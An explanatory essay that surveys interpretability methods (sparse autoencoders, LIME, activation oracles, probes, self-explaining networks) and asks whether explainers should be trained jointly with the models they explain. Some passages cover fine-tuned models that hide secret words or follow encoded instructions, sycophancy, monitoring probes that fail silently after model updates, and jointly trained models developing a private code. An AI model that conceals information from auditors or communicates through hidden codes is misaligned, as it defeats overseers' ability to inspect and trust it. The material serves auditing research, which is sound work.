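# Should explainer models be trained jointly with the models they explain?

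## What an explainer is, and what can be trained together with it

Large language models and other neural networks learn their behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Interpretability research tries to recover those rules, or useful parts of them, from the trained network. Researchers now do some of this work by training one model to describe what another one does. The model under study is the explained model (many papers call it the "target model"), and the model or module that produces the descriptions is the explainer. Researchers can train the explainer after the explained model is finished, or train the two together. They disagree about which is better, partly because they use "joint training" for several different set-ups.

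### Activations, gradients and freezing

Given the words "Paris is the capital of", a language model assigns a high probability to "France" as the next word. To do this, it turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites it. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) writes this process as x → h → y, from inputs through hidden representations to outputs, and describes an explanation as something that helps to answer which information from x is present in h and how it influences y. In the paper's example, a direction in the space of activations (a particular pattern across the numbers) is strongly present when the model processes "Tokyo", "NYC" or "Paris". A good explanation of that direction is "city names", and an explainer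 would take the direction as input and output those words.

Both networks' abilities come from their weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a model with one weight, w = 2, multiplies its input by that weight. For the input 3 it should output 9, but it outputs 6, so the loss, here the squared error, is 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, w increases to 2.18 and the output to 6.54. After enough repetitions, w gets close to 3.

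Freezing a weight means skipping its update. If the output is u × w × 3 and w is frozen at 2, the error still reaches u through w, but only u changes, ending at 1.5. An explained model can be frozen in the same way. It supplies activations, and gradients may pass through it, but its weights stay the same. Anything an auditor learns about it afterwards therefore applies to the model people already use.

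### Autoencoders

Several explainers borrow their design from the autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network trained to make its output match its input. An encoder converts the input into an internal code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. The reconstruction loss measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. If the code were as large as the input, the network could simply copy the input, so designers traditionally make the code smaller, which forces the network to find a concise description.

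An autoencoder for rectangles might take four numbers as input (width, height, perimeter and area) and compress them into a code of two. The encoder could pass on the width and height, from which the decoder can compute the rest. It could also pass on the sum of the two sides and their difference, from which the decoder can recover all four numbers exactly. The reconstruction loss is zero either way, so training doesn't favour width and height, even though a person reading the code would find them easier to understand.

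A sparse autoencoder applies the idea to a language model's activations, and it obtains a concise description in another way. Its code is much wider than the activation, but a penalty keeps nearly all the entries at zero for any one input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted sparse autoencoders to activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models. For an activation x, the encoder computes the strength of each feature i as

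fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths, along with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The loss, averaged over many activations, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

Its first part measures reconstruction error, and its second penalizes activity, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. The second part includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

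The largest of these autoencoders had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). For all three sizes that Templeton and colleagues tried, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

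Researchers chose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" later, after looking at the passages on which the feature was most active. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the description fitted such passages. The loss has no term for labels. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and noted that the method's objective in general rewards reconstruction and sparsity. Separate tests are needed to establish whether a feature's label is accurate, whether the language model uses the feature in its computation, and whether the feature is useful for any practical task. Templeton and colleagues (2024) conceded that they lacked rigorous methods for testing whether the model uses a feature.

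### Four arrangements

The plainest way to tell the set-ups apart is to ask which weights move.

| Which weights move | What the training signal is | What could adapt to what |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's alone; the explained model is frozen | Agreement with something measured on the explained model: its outputs, its activations, or explanations from an existing method | The explainer to the explained model, and to the quirks of the method that supplies the measurements |
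| The explainer's and those of a partner that reads its explanations; the explained model is frozen | How well the partner recovers an activation or an answer from the explanation | The explainer and its partner to each other |
| The explained model's and the explainer's | Success at the task, either by way of the explanation or with an added term that scores it | The explained model and the explainer to each other |
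| One shared set, which produces both the behaviour and the account of it | A reward for the task and a reward for the account | The account to the behaviour, the behaviour to the account, and both to whatever does the grading |

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, is a simple example of an explainer trained alone. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) summarises the method. LIME takes a finished model and one input, collects the model's outputs on slightly altered versions of that input, and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and the finished model never uses them to make a prediction. Sparse autoencoders also leave the explained model unchanged; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists a frozen base model as part of the standard recipe. They fit the top row a little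 awkwardly, since an encoder and a decoder do train together. But the decoder can only add up fixed directions, and a labeller outside the training run supplies the words of the explanation.

Li and colleagues' work also belongs in the top row, although they write about models that explain themselves. They ran existing interpretability methods on a language model and used the results as correct answers for training explainers, one of which started as a copy of that model. A footnote says that training changes only the explainer's weights, not those of the explained model. The trained copy therefore describes the original model, which is now a different network.

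When the explainer has a partner, there need be no correct answers at all. In a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model puts an activation into words and another rebuilds the activation from the words. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, sets this objective beside one in which the explained model learns too. With V for the model that writes the words, R for the one that reads them and h for the activation, the frozen version is

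maximise cos(R(V(h)), h) over V and R,

where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The weights of the explained model, θ, do not appear among the things to adjust. In Dingeto's alternative they do:

minimise L_LM(θ) + w · L_φ(h(θ), y) over θ and φ.

Here L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, φ is the weights of small predictors trained to read chosen facts y from the activation h, and w sets how much their loss counts. Because h now depends on θ, training can lower the second term by improving the predictors or by changing the activations they read.

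Other designs in the same row make the explanation a step in the computation. Al-Shedivat and colleagues built a network that turns an input, such as a satellite image of a district, into a small linear model. That linear model alone then predicts whether the households there are poor, using readable features such as survey answers about housing and water supply. Its coefficients are the explanation. A related design has a selector that picks out part of a text and a predictor that classifies from that part alone. Two networks used in sequence are not always trained jointly. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, compared a jointly trained pair of this type with pipelines that trained the selector first, on passages people had marked, and the predictor separately.

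*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides methods into post hoc and model-based. Post hoc methods take a trained model as input and leave its accuracy unchanged. Model-based methods constrain the model so that people can understand it more easily, which can lower its accuracy. This division separates the top two rows of the table from the third, but it puts an explainer that learned from outside answers in the same class as one that learned from a partner, and these two can go wrong in different ways.

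The bottom row covers models trained to report on themselves. In OpenAI's work on "confessions", a model writes a separate admission after its main answer and is rewarded for honesty there regardless of how well it did the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this method trains the same weights the model uses for its normal work, so honesty training could in principle affect performance. It proposes instead putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that stays switched off while the main model acts, so training the adapter cannot change what the main model does. The adapter is therefore an explainer for a frozen model, although from outside both methods look like a model talking about itself.

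### Faithful, plausible and sufficient

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the explained model represents or how it reaches its output, and plausible if it looks right to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two separate, because in many papers researchers measured one and wrote as if they had measured the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge no reason for suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs.

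A computer can score an explanation's sufficiency. For explanations that consist of extracts from the input, DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency as the model's confidence in its answer given the full text minus its confidence given the extract alone. If a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive, and 93% confident when it receives only the words "a joy from start to finish", the difference is 0.02, so the extract is nearly sufficient. A companion measure, comprehensiveness, is the confidence lost when those words are removed. If the model is only 40% confident given the rest of the review, the score is 0.55. Both scores depend on which model reads the text, as *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) notes. By extension, a prose explanation is sufficient if another model can recover from it the answer or activation it describes.

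An invented example shows how far sufficiency can be from faithfulness. A bank has a model that approves or refuses loans by looking only at the applicant's postcode. The bank freezes this model and trains an explainer to write one sentence about each decision. A second model reads the sentence, but not the application, and guesses the decision. Both earn a reward when the guess is right. Eventually the explainer writes "The repayment history was decisive" for every refusal and "The income was decisive" for every approval, and the second model always guesses correctly. The explanations are fully sufficient, and they are plausible because loan officers do weigh income and repayment history, but they are all false. An inspector could discover this by changing the repayment history on a refused application and running the bank's model again, which would still refuse the loan. Changing the postcode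 could reverse the decision. The reward depends only on whether the guess is right, so it would be just as high if the two sentences were swapped and the second model learned the new convention. Such a convention is a private code, meaning a way for models trained together to pass information that the explanation does not state on its ordinary reading.

Some real users of explanations are auditors, like the bank's inspector. Murdoch and colleagues name regulatory pressure and fairness among the reasons people audit a model's predictions through interpretations of them, and Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An auditor needs faithful explanations, but nobody can write faithfulness directly into a loss. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that a model's decision process is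 not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The loss must therefore use a proxy, such as agreement with labels or recovery by a partner. Training will improve the score on that proxy in any way the weights being trained allow, which may not make the explanations more faithful.

If the bank trains all three networks together, the loan model can change too. It might come to rely on repayment history and income, which would make the explainer's false sentences true. Or it might keep using the postcode, and the sentences would stay false but still work as signals to the second model. The second model's guesses would be equally good either way.

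## The case for explaining a finished model with a separate explainer

If a bank finishes its loan model before fitting an explainer to it, the model's weights cannot have shifted to suit the explainer. Fitting the explainer also doesn't change the model's decisions or accuracy. An inspector who distrusts the explainer can fit another by a different method and check both against the same model.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a practical case for model-agnostic explainers, which need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model, however complicated. The usual alternative at the time was to replace opaque models with simpler ones that people can inspect directly, such as decision trees or short lists of rules. The paper argues that this gives up too much accuracy. To judge whether a sentence is positive, for example,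 a model has to handle a huge vocabulary and words like "not" that reverse the meaning of their neighbours, and no short list of rules can do that accurately.

A separate explainer can also suit readers, who differ in how much detail they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A team that commits to one interpretable type of model also fixes the form of its explanations, and may have to retrain its users when a better model comes along. With a separate explainer, the team can replace the model and keep the format, or explain two rival models in the same terms. In the group's earlier experiments, online workers with no expertise used explanations of this kind to pick which of two classifiers would generalize better.

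### How a local explanation is fitted

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend LIME. For an input x and an explained model f, it looks for the simple model g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G.

G is a family of simple models, usually linear. L measures how far g's outputs are from f's on altered copies of x, and Πₓ makes the copies closest to x count most. Ω penalizes complexity in g, such as a large number of words with non-zero weights.

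Take the sentence "This is not bad." and suppose that a classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "not" the probability is 0.1, without "bad" it is 0.4, and without either it is 0.5. If each deletion halves how much a copy counts, and we leave Ω aside, the best linear fit is

0.1 + 0.5 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0.2 × (1 if "bad" is present).

So according to the explanation, both words help make the sentence positive. Ribeiro and colleagues got the same pattern from a real neural network, and they point out that only the combination of the two words was responsible. The fit is good near the original sentence, where it gives 0.8 instead of 0.9, but already poor for "This is bad", where it gives 0.3 instead of 0.1. It is unreliable for "bad" in other sentences.

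Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such explanations can be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model may use the same word differently in different places. They also accept that a black box may be unacceptable where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation.

### Inputs the model never saw in training

A more basic difficulty is that deleting parts of an input produces strange inputs. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cows from camels. To check that the sky in a photograph doesn't matter, an explainer might paint it a uniform colour. But the network wasn't trained on pictures like that, so its output may change drastically, and the explainer will then mark the sky as important.

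Bhalla and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They define an attribution as the smallest set of pixels that keeps the model's output nearly unchanged, on average, when random draws from a distribution Q replace all the other pixels. They define the signal as the pixels that carry information about the label. If the signal has no redundancy, and the classifier is both optimal and robust to this kind of replacement, the attribution recovers the signal exactly. Without that robustness, the attribution doesn't recover the signal exactly.

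I don't think this proves that the attributions are unfaithful. A network that reacts to a painted sky does depend on the sky in painted pictures, so an attribution that highlights the sky there is correct. But users want to know what the network depends on in ordinary photographs. The theorem also takes the pixels that are useful for the task as its ground truth. A badly trained network may respond to useless pixels, and a faithful explanation would have to highlight them.

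The remedy that Bhalla and colleagues propose loses part of the advantage of a separate explainer, because it explains a modified copy of the finished model rather than the model itself. Their method alternates between finding the important pixels and training the copy to give the same answer when the other pixels are erased. A further term in the loss keeps the copy's outputs close to the original's. The resulting explanations are easier to trust.

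Others have tried to improve the explainer instead. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (2026) trains a network to produce attributions for a given target model, which avoids fitting a new linear model for every input. The explainer first learns from earlier methods' explanations, filtered to remove the less faithful ones, and then increasingly from an objective derived from faithfulness itself. In tests on images, text and tables, it beat all the earlier methods on every faithfulness metric. This is real progress for post hoc explainers, but high scores are partly to be expected because the training aims at the same optimum as the metrics. Many common metrics also alter the input, as the sufficiency score does when it runs a model on an extract alone, so they have the same problem as the painted sky.

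### Asking questions about activations

LIME doesn't use the model's internals. When researchers have access to a language model's activations, they can train a second language model to answer questions about them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task in *LatentQA* (2024) and trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended the idea in *Activation Oracles* (2025) to explainers meant to answer any question about an activation.

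An activation oracle starts as a copy of the explained model, and training changes only an adapter added to the copy. The explained model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the program adds the activation v to the vector h that it finds at the placeholder:

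h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. The copy then processes the activation much as it would process a word.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on three kinds of data. The first consists of Pan and colleagues' conversations, in which the assistant has a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), such as one telling it to talk like a pirate. The oracle has to answer questions about those instructions from the activations. The second consists of seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions. For the third, the oracle receives activations from a short stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after it. Any text works for this task, so the supply is practically unlimited. The full set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for a model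 with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. Some had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, so what they learned carried over to the fine-tuned copies. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

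### Does the answer come from the activation?

An explainer of this sort is itself a capable language model, so it can answer a question correctly without learning anything about the model it explains. Suppose the explained model reads "United States" and someone asks the explainer for the country's currency. The explainer could recover those words from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Researchers call the recovery step text inversion. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether explainers ever do more than this. Privileged information here means information that an auditor can get from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

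Their first test leaves out the activations. On six sets of factual questions from earlier work, a LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy. The same language model, given the input text and the question but no activations, also averaged 64%. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the decoder averaged 61% and the text alone 68%. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues next trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. By my calculation from their scores, that copy also averaged 64%. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that an explainer has extracted the explained model's knowledge.

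A harder test uses facts that only the explained model has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the explained model on biographies of invented people, then asked the decoder about those people. When the attributes fit stereotypes about the names, the decoder gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the names, and to zero when they used invented attributes. They also tested a decoder that had learned the invented facts on an explained model that had not. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, because it was answering from its own training.

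Zero accuracy might also mean that the activations did not contain the facts in a usable form. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, and their oracles reached about 14% on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained explainer. They note that the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The knowledge may have been too brittle for any explainer to read well, but an auditor still could not rely on an explainer with 14% accuracy.

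Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for the same weakness in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a fact. The complete problem might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete one only the floor area. They then took short, uninformative phrases from the model's working on the complete problem and inserted them into its working on the incomplete one. The oracle inspected the same tokens each time, but the model's state should have differed because one problem lacked a necessary fact. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both problems on whether information was missing. In another test, it had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and it kept producing 10 and 12,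 whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

The first of these results is stronger evidence because the test holds the text fixed and varies only what lies behind it. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic result could partly reflect a fixed bias towards certain numbers. They also found that an oracle asked about politically censored topics did as well or better without activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), therefore recommends that every future evaluation include a run without activations.

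### Better oracles

Some of these failures come from how the oracles were trained. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspected that LatentQA's questions were often impossible to answer from the activations, which would teach an oracle to guess. They created new questions by having a language model split another model's reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The new questions, together with changes such as feeding in several layers at once, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions gave the largest single gain.

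Bauer and colleagues also dispute one of Jakkli and colleagues' results, on whether an oracle can detect sycophancy (a model changing its answer to please the user). Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like chance. Bauer and colleagues therefore compared how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes" in different cases. This is usually scored with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. I don't think this settles the matter, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs, none higher than about 0.60. Their dataset had only 20 prompts, though, so neither figure should be given much weight alone.

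Wrong answers remain common, but repeating the question is an easy way to filter them. Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle for a secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases. They also trained oracles for particular tasks, and none outperformed a simple linear probe, a small classifier trained to read one given fact from activations. A probe may be the better tool for an auditor who already knows what to look for.

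Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that explainers can do more than text inversion, in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their explainers had trained alongside a partner that reads the explanations, which a later section covers, but the test applies to any explainer. They made three copies of each of four base models, one concealing the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained the words. The explainers named the copy's own word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

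It is less clear how far this generalizes. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles are very good at detecting a faint "pirate" vector added to a model's activations, and they suggest that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may have a similar effect. If so, the secret would affect every activation, which would make it easier to detect than a passing doubt about an arithmetic step.

### When the explained model changes

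The case so far assumes that the finished model won't change. In practice, developers compress models to make them cheaper to run and fine-tune them for new purposes. LIME can still explain the changed model because it fits a new approximation for each prediction. An explainer that has learned to read the original model's activations may become less accurate.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether linear probes still work after the model they were trained on is updated. Each probe was trained to detect one of four things in a model's activations, such as a harmful request or personal data. Duan then froze the probes, updated the two explained models in twelve ways and tested the probes again, making 2,520 comparisons. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, fewer than 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUC. After fine-tuning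 with an adapter, 43% did, or 54% when the model had been quantized first. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data degraded most and probes for refusals least.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly survived. Fine-tuning had moved it to a different direction in activation space, and the old probe missed it. Duan repairs this by running the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases in the test. The standard for a repair was fairly lenient (recovering half the loss, or getting back above 0.70), but the probes for personal data returned almost exactly to their original level.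 The method requires keeping the old model, or at least its activations.

Dingeto observed a much faster decline in small language models that were still in training. Probes that had matched a model fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps. Here too, a map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the loss, so training had stretched or skewed the activation space as well as rotating it. Dingeto concludes that anyone who uses probes to monitor a model during training must recalibrate them routinely. An auditor who skips this would get no warning, because an outdated probe still returns a score for every input.

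Explainers that answer in words seem to hold up better, at least when the model is only lightly fine-tuned. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles and Torrielli and colleagues' explainers all read fine-tuned copies without retraining. Retraining can even make an explainer worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that, after training on a fine-tuned model, could no longer name the concept the fine-tuning had introduced. The concept was still present in the oracles' middle layers, but they failed later, when turning it into a word. The failing oracles were usually confident. An oracle trained on the original model could still recover the concept, so an auditor who retrains an explainer has good reason to keep the old one and compare their answers.

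## The case for building the explanation into the model

When a model changes, a separate explainer can stop describing it accurately, and the user may get no warning. Developers can avoid this by making the explanation a step in the model's own computation and training the weights that produce it in the same run as the weights that use it. The main attraction of this approach is that the model cannot reach an output without going through the explanation.

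### Why a second model must disagree with the first

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explainer were readable and matched its model on every input, nobody would need the model. A bank, for example, could let the explainer decide on loans. An explainer that people keep beside a black box must therefore disagree with it on some inputs. If the two agree on 90% of loan applications, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

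Even an explainer that matched every prediction could misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explainer could match the predictions closely with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the tool's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

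The race example is stronger than the argument from disagreement, because the race rule is false and would still pass the usual test of agreement. The argument from disagreement shows that an explanation can't be both complete and simpler than the model, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "This model never uses the applicant's postcode" leaves out nearly everything about the model and may be accurate.

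Rudin proposes restricting the model to a form that people can read. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

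A rule list needs no separate explainer because the model is its own explanation. This is harder with photographs, since nobody can read a rule about thousands of pixels. A deep network first has to turn the pixels into something readable, and that network has to be trained too.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They replace the inputs with a small number of concepts, h₁ to hₖ, which one network computes from the input x. A second network computes the weights, θ₁ to θₖ, afresh for every input. The prediction is

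f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

The concepts and their weights are the explanation, and they compute the output.

Suppose a loan model has two concepts, steady income and missed payments. For one applicant, the first network gives them the values 0.8 and 0.5, and the second gives them the weights 2.0 and −1.5. The score is

2.0 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.75 = 0.85,

and the bank approves any score above zero. Income contributed 1.6 in the applicant's favour, and missed payments counted 0.75 against.

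In an ordinary linear model, the applicant could also use the weights to predict how a change would affect the score. With a weight of −1.5, raising missed payments from 0.5 to 0.6 should lower the score to 0.70. But the weight network computes new weights for the altered application. If it now gave income a weight of 2.5, the score would rise to 1.10, and the weight of −1.5 would have misled the applicant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. The weight network could even determine the score by itself. It could produce any score F(x) by setting θ₁(x) to F(x)/h₁(x), provided h₁(x) isn't zero, and every other weight to zero.

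Their answer is a penalty on weights that change too quickly:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the rate at which the output changes with each input, and J(x) contains the same rates for the concepts. The product θ(x)ᵀJ(x) is the rate at which the output would change if the weights were constant. In the loan example, if we treat the two concepts as the inputs, the score actually rises at a rate of (1.10 − 0.85)/0.1 = 2.5 as missed payments increase. The stated weight is −1.5, so the mismatch is 4, and training would reduce that mismatch.

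The concepts are the code of an autoencoder, and a sparsity requirement keeps most of them inactive for any one input. The complete loss is

L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h,

where L_y measures prediction errors, L_h measures reconstruction errors, and λ and ξ set how much the last two terms count. Training updates the concept network, the weight network and the decoder together. As with a sparse autoencoder, nothing in the loss measures whether people can understand the concepts, and they interpret each one afterwards from the training examples that activate it most.

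On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network was 99.11% accurate without the stability penalty and 98.7% accurate with the strongest penalty tested. On the COMPAS data it was 82.0% accurate, compared with 78.5% for a simple linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 78.6% accurate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of that size.

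To measure stability, they searched near each input for the point where the explanation changed most. The self-explaining network was far more stable than LIME and the other post hoc methods on every dataset they compared. In one case, adding faint noise to an image of a digit changed an ordinary network's predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, but the post hoc explanations changed visibly.

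An auditor needs more than stability, since an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable. The score also overstates the stability of networks with learned concepts. It divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, so a network whose concepts change a lot gets a better score. This doesn't affect the results on tabular data such as COMPAS, for which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the inputs themselves as concepts.

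They tested faithfulness by setting one weight at a time to zero and checking whether the prediction fell most for the concepts with the most relevance. Removing a concept this way subtracts exactly θᵢhᵢ from the score, whereas a post hoc method would have to delete part of the input, which causes the painted-sky problem. But the exact subtraction also makes the test easy to pass. It shows that the network adds up its terms, but not whether "missed payments" is a fair name for h₂.

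### Two relatives

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) describes networks that compute each prediction from its explanation, a small linear model. An encoder produces that model by blending entries from a learned dictionary of linear models, and training updates the encoder and dictionary together to reduce prediction errors. Al-Shedivat and colleagues built one such network to predict the poverty of households in Uganda from satellite images and survey answers. The encoder read the images and had 32 dictionary entries to draw on, but it nearly always chose one of two, one mainly for towns and the other for the countryside. The network was 81.5% accurate, compared with 75.7% for a single linear model of the survey answers. On film reviews, a network of the same design had an error rate of 6.9%, about half that of the ordinary network they trained for comparison,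 although others had already reached 8.1% with a network similar to the ordinary one. They conclude that learning to predict and explain jointly is often advantageous.

They also tried to show that post hoc explanations can mislead. They added noise to the readable features but left the ordinary network's own inputs clean. LIME still found linear models of the noisy features that reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly, so a user would have had no sign that the features were worthless. The contextual network became less accurate as the noise increased, which would alert its developers. This is an advantage, but the test puts LIME at a disadvantage because LIME normally uses features taken from the model's own input.

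The contextual network's explanation covers only part of how it reaches an answer. It shows how the survey answers count once the encoder has chosen the weights, but not what in the image led to that choice. On MNIST, a plain linear model of the pixels gets 8.00% of digits wrong, while a contextual network whose linear models use the same pixels gets 0.76% wrong. The improvement must come from how the encoder chooses the linear model, which nobody can read. At the extreme, a dictionary could contain one model with a huge positive constant and one with a huge negative constant, so that the encoder's choice between them would determine every answer, though a careful reader would at least see the constant.

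*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduced FLINT, in which an ordinary classifier makes the prediction without using the explanation. A separate interpreter takes some of the classifier's hidden layers as input, condenses them into a few dozen attributes and uses a linear layer to predict the classifier's answer from them. Training updates both, along with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the attributes. Besides the classification loss, the training objective has terms for agreement between the two answers, for accurate reconstruction of the image, and for using few attributes per image but different ones across images. The last term is partly meant to keep the attributes from being the classifier's class scores in a different order.

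On all four image datasets, the classifier's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the same network trained alone. In the same comparison, a self-explaining neural network did about as well as the ordinary network on sketches, but scored 77.8% on CIFAR-10, against the ordinary network's 84.7%. Routing the prediction through an explanation may therefore reduce accuracy on photographs more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's results suggested.

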